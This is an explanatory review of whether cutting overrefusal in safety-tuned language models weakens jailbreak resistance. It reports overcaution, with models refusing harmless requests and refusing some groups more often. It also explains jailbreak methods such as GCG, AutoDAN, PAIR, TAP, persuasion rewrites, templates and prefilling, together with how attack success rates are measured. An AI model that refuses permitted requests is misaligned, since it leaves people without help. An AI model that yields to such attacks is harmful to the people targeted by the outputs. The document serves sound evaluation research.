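# Does reducing overrefusal in safety-tuned language models weaken their resistance to jailbreaks?

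## Refusals, jailbreaks and the suspected trade-off

A large language model generates text using probabilities it learns from a vast body of writing during pretraining. Pretraining does little to teach it to withhold harmful information, such as instructions for a burglary. Companies that release chat models therefore train them further to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety tuning. A well-known side effect is overrefusal, in which the model also refuses harmless requests that merely look harmful. Developers try to reduce overrefusal, but a model that refuses less readily may also be more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round its refusals.

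### How safety tuning teaches refusal

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. They collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and mix these pairs with ordinary requests and helpful answers. They then adjust the model to make those replies more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, gives the rule of thumb that when only about 5% of the training pairs are refusals, the model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

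Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training objective as a weighted sum:

loss = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

The loss on a pair is high when the model gives the target reply a low probability. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the model trains only on refusals, and lower values put more weight on staying helpful.

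Preference training usually follows. People compare pairs of replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and learns from the compared pairs directly (*RISA*, 2026). Developers can also replace human comparisons with a fixed rule that checks whether a reply is harmful.

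These methods all train the model on examples rather than a definition of harm, so it learns whatever features of the examples predict a refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, illustrate this with the questions "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on safety data in the usual format. The model refused both questions and recommended caution when handling balloons. The balloon question is a pseudo-harmful prompt, a harmless request whose wording resembles a harmful one.

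Xue and colleagues attribute overrefusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, also contains "Can you help me" and "create a video", and training the model to refuse the request ties those phrases to refusal as well. To test this, the researchers used another model to remove the harmful part of each training request, then gave the harmless remainder to a version of Llama 3 with its safety tuning removed. It refused 3.6% of the remainders. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and with α at 0.2 it still refused 71%. The 71% fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the remainders until they shared only a general theme with the training data.

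### Jailbreaks

A plain harmful request is one that the user sends as written, with no disguise. A jailbreak is a change to the request, or to how the model is run, meant to make the model comply. Most attacks belong to one of three families:

- In hand-written attacks, a person devises a framing, such as a role for the model to play, and reuses it for many requests.
- In optimization attacks, a program searches for added text that makes a compliant answer more probable.
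- In attacks written by a language model, one model drafts disguises for the request and revises them after seeing how the target responds.

Other attacks leave the request unchanged and supply the opening words of the model's answer. Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it produces a response judged successful. Adversarial robustness is the model's ability to keep withholding harmful help when attacked.

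### Who bears each mistake

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) includes a borderline case in which a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. It holds that a model should answer, since a safe and helpful reply exists. When a model refuses such requests, people with legitimate needs go without help, and some groups are affected more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and found that Llama-3-8B refused a user who had written about being proud to be Jewish. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos.

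When a model helps with something harmful, it usually harms someone outside the conversation, such as the target of fraud or harassment. A refused user knows about the refusal and can rephrase, but the victim doesn't know about the exchange and can't change it. Protection is also uneven. The worst result for any group in the audit came from Airavata, an Indian model, which produced harmful content in response to 9% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities.

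### Three questions that papers often merge

"Does less refusal mean less safety?" can mean at least three things.

- If developers make a model refuse less, does it answer more plain harmful requests?
- Does it fall more often to jailbreaks?
- Across the models that exist, do those that refuse less also tend to be less robust, whatever the cause?

Reducing overrefusal can leave a model almost as resistant to plain harmful requests as before. Refusals in safety data typically open with a stock apology and then explain what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim fine-tuned models on 256 safety examples, with or without the apology, and kept everything else the same. Dropping the apology raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate (the share of requests it answers) from 39% to 71% on the harmless prompts of XSTest, a hand-written overrefusal test. Compliance stayed at 2% on AdvBench, a set of plain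 harmful requests, and rose from 2% to 6% on another such set.

Kim and Kim's results do not settle what happens under attack. On four fixed benchmarks that they describe as jailbreak-style, the average rate of harmful compliance barely changed, from 21% to 20%. But they did not search for prompts that would break these particular models, as a real attacker could. Plain harmful requests are about the easiest for a safety-tuned model to refuse, so a model may keep refusing all of them even if it has become easier to jailbreak.

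Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) show in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that models can refuse plain harmful requests yet still produce harmful replies when jailbroken. They gave 100 plain harmful requests to four small open models and took each model's most probable reply. None of the replies was harmful. Then they wrapped requests in 18 known jailbreak templates and sampled 100 replies for each combination. Three of the models gave at least one harmful reply to every request, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 77% of them. These figures somewhat overstate the attacks' success, because one harmful reply in 1,800 was enough to count and the sampling seems to have covered only 30 of the requests. The difference between the two tests therefore reflects repeated sampling as well as the templates. Still, all four models had the same score on the plain requests, so that test could not have predicted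 that Llama would resist jailbreaks best.

The effect on jailbreak resistance may also depend on which refusals developers remove. Some harmless prompts look like jailbreaks because they put an innocent request behind a role-play preamble or an assigned persona. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters refused such prompts in 17.5% of its sampled replies. Training a model to answer them weakens its reaction to cues that hand-written jailbreaks share. Reducing overrefusal can also mean training a model to answer harmless questions that sound criminal, such as how to blow up a balloon, which doesn't directly weaken that reaction.

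Studies comparing existing models have produced contradictory results. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones (1 would mean that the two rankings were identical). Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, found a correlation of 0.84 across 24 newer models, using freshly generated prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas report practically no correlation (−0.03) between overrefusal and harmful compliance, and conclude that the two are independent. Their result depends heavily on Airavata, which scored badly on both measures. Without it, the published figures for 18 of the other models give a correlation of about −0.4, meaning that models with more overrefusal tended to comply less with harmful prompts, which is the pattern the other two teams found, but weaker.

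A developer could not predict the effect of changing one model even from a perfect correlation, because companies differ in many ways besides how readily their models refuse. These comparisons also provide little evidence about jailbreaks, since the harmful prompts were mostly plain requests, or partly reworded ones in *SSP-Bench*, rather than attacks built to defeat a given model.

The terminology adds to the confusion. Xue and colleagues present their results as defence against jailbreaks and report attack success rates, but most of those rates are the share of plain harmful requests that the model did not refuse. Only their tests on Llama 2 include an actual attack.

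### What a trade-off curve is

A graph of refusals can show the share of harmless requests that a model refuses on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful requests that it refuses on the vertical axis. A model that refuses everything is at the top right, one that answers everything is at the bottom left, and the best position is the top left corner. If a developer makes a model more or less cautious without making it any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, the model moves along a curve between the two extremes, and any improvement on one axis makes it worse on the other.

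Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates movement along the curve from a change of curve. Let H be the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless ones. With z as the function that turns a share into a position on the standard normal distribution, the two quantities are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first, d′, measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, which determines the model's curve. The second, c, gives the model's position on that curve, with lower values for models that refuse more readily. A model with d′ = 2.36 that refuses 20% of harmless requests refuses about 94% of harmful ones. If its developer cuts overrefusal to 5% by moving along the same curve, the refusal of harmful requests drops to about 76%. A model with d′ = 3.2 could refuse 5% of harmless requests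 and still refuse 94% of harmful ones. Improving both rates at once therefore requires a higher d′.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this to 13 models. They changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. As the instructions went from vague to explicit, and then to explicit with a default for doubtful cases, c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, while separation (d′) hardly changed (2.36, 2.35, 2.41). However, d′ differed greatly between models. Rewriting the instructions therefore mostly moves a model along its curve, while models trained differently can have different curves. The harmful items were again mostly plain requests.

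To show jailbreak resistance, the vertical axis must instead be the share of attacks that the model withstands. *TERM* (2026) plots a new defence and seven existing ones this way. On all three models tested, the new defence has the highest average defence rate and the lowest overrefusal.

A model can do well on one of these plots and badly on the other. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.2% of harmful ones, compared with 3.7% and 0.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Under the 18 templates that Kapoor and colleagues used, Qwen failed on every request and Llama on 77%. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but here the model that looked safer on plain requests failed more often under the templates.

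### Inherent, or a product of crude training?

Some argue that the trade-off is inherent. One reason is that a thief and a shopkeeper can type the same question about shoplifting, and no training can teach a model to tell identical text apart. Another comes from experiments on models' internal activations. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers suppressed refusal by removing a single direction from these activations, and made the model refuse harmless prompts by adding it. If the same direction drives refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, weakening it should reduce both. Deniz and colleagues likewise write of a "single refusal axis", but they blame current training objectives, so better ones might avoid the trade-off.

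The other camp blames overrefusal on the training data. On this view, stock apologies and badly matched examples teach a model to react to words like "kill" or "blow up", and better examples would remove the mistaken refusals without affecting refusals of harmful requests. Kim and Kim's experiment is good evidence for this, at least for plain requests. Cui and colleagues also found that newer models typically overrefuse less than their predecessors. But in their results, later versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, refused fewer toxic prompts as well as fewer harmless ones.

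The two positions are partly compatible. Ambiguous requests set some limit on how good the trade-off can get, and present models may be well short of that limit. Xue and colleagues found evidence for both positions. They replaced about 22,000 generic harmless training examples with 248 built from the leftover parts of harmful requests. In Llama 2, refusals of ordinary user questions fell from 33% to 12%. When the researchers attacked the model by supplying the opening of its answer, the attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests rose from 18% to 25%, from 0% to 5% and from 3% to 6%.

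## How an attack success rate is defined

An attack success rate is a percentage that depends on five choices: which harmful requests the researchers used, which attack they applied, which model they attacked and with what settings, how they judged the responses, and how they combined repeated attempts at the same request. The same model can therefore have different attack success rates.

### From responses to a rate

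Researchers start with a behaviour set, a fixed list of harmful requests. The attack turns each request into one or more altered prompts, and the model responds. The response depends partly on settings such as the system prompt, the maximum length and the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each word. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable next word, so repeating a prompt doesn't help the attacker. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can produce different responses. A judge (a rule, a classifier, a language model or a person) then decides whether each response counts as a success.

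Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common formula for combining these decisions. With n requests and up to K responses to each:

ASR(K) = (1/n) × (number of requests for which at least one of the K responses passes the judge)

K is the number of attempts allowed per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the formula gives the share of requests that an attack eventually breaks, not the share of attacks that work. If 89 attempts at a request fail and the 90th succeeds, the request counts as broken, just as it would if the first attempt had worked.

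The budget can therefore matter more than the attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the probability that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. Repeated attempts therefore partly explain the high rates that Kapoor and colleagues found.

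The calculation applies to a single request, and some requests are more likely to succeed than others. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average chance is 1%, and the ASR is still 1% after 90 attempts at each. Some attacks also use failed attempts to adjust later ones, which makes those more likely to succeed.

Counting responses leaves out much of the effort an attack takes. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, ran two attacks against Vicuna, an early open chat model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an optimization attack, succeeded on 80% of the requests and used about 256,000 queries for each. PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request, succeeded on 69% with an average of 34 queries. If a judge scores only the final response from GCG's search, all those queries count as one attempt in the formula.

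Some researchers instead average over all attempts, which gives the chance that a typical attempt works. Others test several jailbreak templates and report the result for the one that works on the most requests. Suppose ten templates each work on a different tenth of the requests. The best template has an ASR of 10%, but an attacker who tries all ten succeeds on every request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use the label "Top-1" for both calculations.

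Real attacks show the same gap. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 jailbreaks on three models and scored the responses from 0 to 1. The best single jailbreak averaged about 0.74. Picking the most effective jailbreak for each request raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99.

### Behaviour sets and their faults

Five behaviour sets recur in this literature. The oldest is AdvBench, 520 requests that researchers generated with a language model in 2023. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions, so learning to refuse this one topic can lower a model's ASR by up to 4.6 percentage points. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured the similarity of every pair of requests. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests were nearly identical to at least one other. At a looser threshold of 0.85,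 only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. AdvBench therefore provides far less evidence than 520 separate tests would. Some researchers, including Nguyen and colleagues, use only 50 of its requests, chosen to avoid duplicates.

For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 510 behaviours by hand, guided by the usage policies of four AI companies. Of these, 200 are ordinary text requests, 100 come with a supplied document or other context, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 110 involve an image. The team dropped or altered requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. They reserved 410 behaviours for testing and 100 for development, so that nobody would tune an attack on the test items. In a small check, one of the researchers tried to fulfil 20 behaviours from each of several sets with a search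 engine, and managed half of those from AdvBench but none of HarmBench's contextual ones. HarmBench also has duplicates, though fewer. Golchin and Wetter put the share at 16% with the 0.85 threshold.

JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. Chao and colleagues paired each one with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, one harmful behaviour is to outline a business model for a fake charity, and the matching harmless request is for a description of businesses that have misused donations. Researchers can therefore check attack success and overrefusal on the same topics, although Chao and colleagues accept that developers may disagree about whether a model should answer some of the harmless requests. AdvBench supplied 18% of the harmful behaviours, and HarmBench and a related competition supplied 27%, so similar results on two of these sets are not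 fully independent confirmation.

StrongREJECT contains 313 requests, with at least 50 in each of six categories. Souly and colleagues wrote 70% of them. They kept a request only if leading models refused it when asked plainly and a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. These rules make responses easy to grade, but they exclude requests for rare expertise, which worry developers most. A high score therefore doesn't show that a jailbroken model could provide such expertise.

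For SORRY-Bench, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted the requests in ten earlier datasets into 44 topics and found the coverage uneven, with about a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud. They chose or wrote ten requests per topic, 440 in all, and added 20 rewordings of each, such as slang, misspellings and translations. Some of the topics are contentious because the 44 include everything counted as unsafe in any of the earlier datasets. One is legal advice, which most of the models they tested gave and which a developer may well want.

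### What judges count as success

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases. If none of them appears in the response, the attack counts as successful. This method counts gibberish, off-topic text and polite evasions as successes, and it counts an attack as failed if the response apologizes and then complies. Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing the maximum response length could move the ASR by up to 30%. Longer responses gave lower rates, presumably because a longer text has more chances to contain a listed phrase.

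Trained classifiers instead score a response by its content. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 13B to reproduce GPT-4's labels for whether a response carried out the requested behaviour. They count a clear attempt as a success, so a request for malicious code succeeds even if the code has errors. They wanted to measure a model's safeguards separately from its competence.

Souly and colleagues instead ask how useful the response would be to the attacker. They give a language model a rubric, with which it decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. Written as one formula, as by Nguyen and colleagues, the score is:

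score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A non-refusal rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (4 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0 whatever its ratings, and so does a non-refusal with the lowest rating on both scales. A fluent response with no details, rated 1 for specificity and 5 for convincingness, still scores 0.5.

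Souly and colleagues average these scores over all requests. Others count any score above a threshold as a full success, including the 0.625. The average and the success rate can differ, because an average of 0.6 could come from complete answers to 60% of the requests or from mediocre answers to all of them.

A success rate can count every attempt to answer or only useful answers, and the choice matters because jailbreaks can make answers worse. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic, and found the responses generally vacuous or incoherent. They then applied their 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety tuning, which answers harmful requests without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. A judge that scores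 willingness to answer will therefore rate some attacks much higher than a judge that scores usefulness. When Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks, changing the judge moved one attack from first place to last.

Both standards help show whether refusal-reduction tuning weakens a model's resistance to jailbreaks. A model that has started to attempt harmful tasks has lost some of that resistance even if its answers are poor, but the added danger depends on how good they are.

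Human labels remain the reference for all these judges, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on labels for 1,361 responses, using the median of five people's ratings. Human labellers also sometimes disagree. The three experts who labelled responses for JailbreakBench agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

### How well judges agree with people

Chao and colleagues compared six judges' verdicts with the experts' majority verdict on 300 responses, 200 from jailbreak attempts and 100 harmless examples from XSTest.

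| Judge | Agreement with experts | Non-successes wrongly passed | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B with instructions | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Llama Guard, Meta's conversation moderation classifier, has the lowest false positive rate in the table, but it misses most successful attacks. If an attack succeeded on 90% of requests, the ASR measured by a judge with these error rates would be only about 36%.

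The HarmBench classifier does much worse here than in its developers' own test, where it agreed with people on 93.2% of responses, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 and 69.9% for keyword matching. Chao and colleagues attribute its many false positives to the XSTest examples. These probably arise because the classifier checks whether a response does what the request describes, and a good answer to a harmless question does that too. The fault matters little unless a behaviour set includes harmless requests.

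Souly and colleagues tested nine judges on their own labelled responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overestimated success by an average of 0.48, while the average scores from the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric were each within about 0.01 of the human average. They also compared how judges and people ranked the jailbreaks by effectiveness on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The keyword ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one, so keyword matching tended to give higher ranks to attacks that people ranked lower. The correlation was 0.82 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.85 for the rubric. SORRY-Bench has its own small judge, which Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on human labels and which agrees with people more than 80% of the time.

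These figures come from teams testing their own judges. Mu (2026) ran a more independent check in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, testing six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The five that need a general language model all used the same one, so their results compare instructions and procedures rather than the underlying models. JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate, at 92.3% and 95.2%. The StrongREJECT rubric reached 89.5% and 93.0%, and the HarmBench classifier came third on both sets. JADES had some advantage on the first set, which its developers built, but it also led on the second.

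A judge can have high accuracy even if it is poor at identifying successful attacks. Mu's second set has 330 responses, none of them refusals, and people marked only 73 as successes. A judge that labeled every response a failure would be right 78% of the time. A judge using the JailbreakBench instructions was right 85.5% of the time. The published figures imply that it correctly identified 55 successes, missed 18, and labeled 30 failures as successes. It would therefore report an ASR of 26%, when the true rate is 22%. The two rates are close only because the errors partly cancel, which might not happen with another model's responses.

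When a judge wrongly counts some responses as successful attacks, the error inflates the measured ASR more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose that a model never gives harmful help, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its responses as successful attacks. If these errors are independent, the same calculation as before gives a measured ASR of about 60% after 90 attempts. In practice, a judge's errors on similar responses are probably related, which would make the measured ASR rise more slowly. Even so, a judge that is accurate enough to score single attempts may not be accurate enough when an attack succeeds if any of 100 attempts does.

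The labelled responses in all these tests come from models released in 2024 or earlier. It is uncertain how well the same judges handle the longer and more careful responses of current models.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues, a team at Microsoft Research, argue that many published comparisons of ASRs don't support the conclusions that researchers draw from them. They start with a distinction from statistics. A measured ASR is an estimate, calculated from particular requests and responses. The quantity that researchers want to know is the probability that an attack of a certain kind succeeds on requests of a certain kind. Comparing two estimates makes sense only if two conditions hold:

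- Conceptual coherence: the underlying probabilities are themselves worth comparing.
- Measurement validity: each ASR measures its own probability accurately.

Researchers need a threat model to define the underlying probability. Chouldechova and colleagues give it three parts: a criterion for which responses truly count as undesirable, a distribution of harmful goals that the requests come from, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access, resources and knowledge. The judge only approximates the criterion, and the behaviour set is only a sample of the goals.

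Chouldechova and colleagues give a comparison by Huang and colleagues on Llama 2 13B as an example of incoherence. Generation exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's settings, had an ASR of 89%, while GCG had 31%. But generation exploitation drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one response, from the final step of its search. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one.

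They then tested how much the settings themselves contributed. Using the same 100 requests, they sampled 49 responses at each of the 49 settings from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% at almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures. The ASR for the best of 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of them went from practically no chance of success to a small one, so more requests could succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

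Simply repeating a plain request can therefore rival elaborate jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each allowed about 50 attempts, with a single attempt at the plain request. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 31% for the single attempt and 88% for the best jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded. They used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks were below 60%.

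An ASR can be misleading if some of the requests aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues' 160 "harmful" requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities in that set and concluded that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. A high ASR on such a list partly reflects how willing a model is to answer permissible questions.

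Judges are the other source of error. For single attempts, the expected result is:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues consider two models with a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on the first model's responses, the expected ASR is 60%. If it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second model's responses, the expected ASR is 46%. The rates differ by 14 points even though the models are equally robust and the same judge is equally accurate on both.

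Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed which of two models had the higher ASR. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the ASR was 24% for a Claude Haiku model and 40% for a Claude Sonnet model with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a language-model judge. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack, which few jailbreak studies do.

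Single ASRs still have some value under their argument, because one verified harmful response proves that a model can fail, whatever the sampling method. The two conditions matter for claims that one model fails more often than another.

### One model before and after tuning

A developer who trains a model to refuse fewer harmless requests may want to know whether the model has become easier to jailbreak. Comparing it with its earlier version avoids the differences between companies, but the two conditions might still not hold.

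The success rates of the original and tuned versions are comparable only if both are measured with the same requests, system prompt, temperature, response length and attempt budget. With a fixed template, the developer can also send identical prompts to both versions. An optimization attack, however, produces text tailored to one model. If the developer builds that text against the original and reuses it on the tuned version, the tuned version faces only a transferred attack. Transferred attacks usually understate what a determined attacker could do (Chao and colleagues treat them as giving only a lower bound), so the tuned model could look as robust as before when it isn't. For optimization attacks, the developer should instead run the same search afresh on each version, with the same budget.

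Testing each request only once can fail to show that tuning has weakened a model's resistance to jailbreaks. If tuning raises the chance of a harmful response from 0.1% to 1% on every request in a set of 100, a developer who makes one attempt per request would expect at most about one success from either version. With 50 attempts per request, the expected ASR would be about 5% before tuning and 40% after. The developer should therefore report both the single-attempt rate and the rate at a larger number of attempts.

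Evaluators need to check the test requests against the purpose of the tuning. If the test set contains questions that the developer now wants the model to answer, such as those about legal advice in SORRY-Bench, the ASR will rise because the tuning worked. If 10% of the requests are like this, the ASR could rise by as much as 10 percentage points with no loss of robustness. The ASR can also be misleadingly low if the tuning data includes harmful requests from the test set, paired with refusals to keep the model safe. The model may then refuse those requests and still be weaker on others.

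Tuning also changes how the model writes, which can change the judge's error rates. The original model may refuse with a stock apology, which almost any judge recognizes. The tuned model may instead discuss the topic, explain the risks and offer something safe. A keyword judge will count many such responses as successes, and the problem is worse when researchers score both ASR and overrefusal with the same keyword list. Suppose the true success rate stays at 10% after tuning and the judge's TPR is 0.9. If its FPR is 0.02 on the original model's responses and 0.12 on the tuned model's, the measured ASR rises from 10.8% to 19.8%.

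The developer can correct for this by having people label a sample of responses from each version, estimating the judge's error rates separately, and solving the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the tuned model, this gives (0.198 − 0.12) / (0.9 − 0.12) = 0.10, the same as for the original model. The correction works for single attempts, and its accuracy is limited by the quality of the labelled sample.

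Behaviour sets are small, which makes the measured success rate imprecise. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 requests are enough to estimate an average score to within about 5 points either way, with 90% confidence, in the worst case. With 100 requests the margin is about 8 points, which is larger than the rises of 3 to 7 points that Xue and colleagues reported when they changed a model's harmless training data. Testing the model on the same requests before and after tuning helps, because the developer can look at the requests whose outcome changed. A net rise of seven is unlikely to be chance if attacks succeed on seven requests only after tuning and on none only before it, but it could easily be chance if they succeed on 20 only after tuning and 13 only before it.

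## Comparing success rates across attack families

On Vicuna, JailbreakBench reported a higher success rate for GCG than for PAIR. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PAIR, reported the opposite order on the same 100 requests, with success rates of 56% for GCG and 88% for PAIR. Such reversals are common. Attack families differ in what the attacker needs, what the search optimizes for and how many resources it uses, so their success rates don't measure the same thing.

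### Optimization attacks

A search program needs a score that improves as a prompt gets closer to working. Refusals are little help, because a nearly successful prompt and a hopeless one can both get the same refusal. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), who introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, instead score a prompt by how probable it makes a compliant opening, in which the model agrees and restates the request:

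loss = −log P(compliant opening | request + added text)

The attacker needs the model's weights because the search uses gradients. These estimate how the loss would change if the program replaced a given token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes). At each step, the program uses the gradients to list promising replacements, runs the model on a random batch of them and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Chao and colleagues ran 500 steps with 512 candidates each, so GCG made 256,000 queries per request.

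GCG's attack success rate measures how often making a compliant opening more likely leads to a harmful answer, when the attacker has the model's weights and plenty of computing power. A model can agree and then write nothing useful, so the result depends heavily on the judge.

The text that GCG finds is usually gibberish, which a simple filter can detect. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) searches for readable prompts instead. It starts from a human-written jailbreak and uses a language model to reword it into many variants. A genetic algorithm then scores the variants with the same kind of loss as GCG, keeps the best, swaps sentences between others and substitutes words. AutoDAN needs the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients.

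AutoDAN's search stops once the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals, so its attack success rate (ASR) will tend to be high when measured by a keyword judge. Most of its success may also come from the human-written starting prompt. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that this prompt was already very effective on two of their four models before the search had improved it.

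### Attacks written by a language model

PAIR only requires sending prompts and reading replies, so it works on hosted models whose weights are secret. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge classifies whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker model uses the prompt, reply and verdict to write another prompt. Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations per request for up to three rounds each, or at most 90 queries. A successful jailbreak of Vicuna cost less than three cents on average. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests against GPT-4 and 73% against Gemini Pro, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.

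*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR with a method called TAP, in which the attacker model writes several variants of a prompt at each step. An evaluator model discards variants that seem unlikely to work before sending the rest to the target, then scores the target's replies to choose which prompts to develop further. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of 50 AdvBench requests with an average of 29 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 38. With only one variant per step, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without the evaluator's filtering, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but TAP needed nearly twice as many queries. TAP therefore reduces queries to the target by using more computation on the attacker's own models.

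Persuasive rewriting involves less searching. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, listed persuasion techniques from social science and had a language model rewrite each request using them. They report success rates above 92% on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they allowed ten trials per request. Later evaluators often allow fewer trials. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a typical setup with the five most effective of the 40 techniques and one rewrite for each.

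All these success rates depend partly on the attacker model's skill and on which model calls the researchers count. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) allowed each attack the same number of calls to the target model and recorded calls to the attacker model separately. The most successful of their 11 attacks, ReNeLLM, broke 98.7% of HarmBench requests on average across five models and used only 3.9 target calls per request. But it may call the attacker model several times to rewrite a prompt before sending it, and those calls don't count towards the limit.

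### Fixed templates and prefilling

A template attack needs only a collection of known jailbreak prompts. Volunteers have shared many online. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) sorted existing prompts by strategy and studied how 92 people wrote their own. The attack involves no search, and each attempt uses one query. The ASR measures how well the model resists disguises that are already known.

Success rates also depend on how the researchers chose the templates. Chao and colleagues used the ten most successful ones from a public website, and acknowledge that this introduces strong selection bias. On average, these succeeded on 56% of requests against Vicuna, 20% against GPT-3.5 and 3% against GPT-4. Liu and colleagues note that hand-written jailbreaks can become less effective as developers update their models, so a low rate may only mean that the templates are old.

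Well-designed templates can succeed more often than elaborate searches. He and colleagues tested CodeAttack, a set of eight templates that present the request as a programming task. It succeeded on 90.7% of requests on average, while the search methods TAP and PAIR reached 70.3% and 60.8% with up to 100 calls to the target model.

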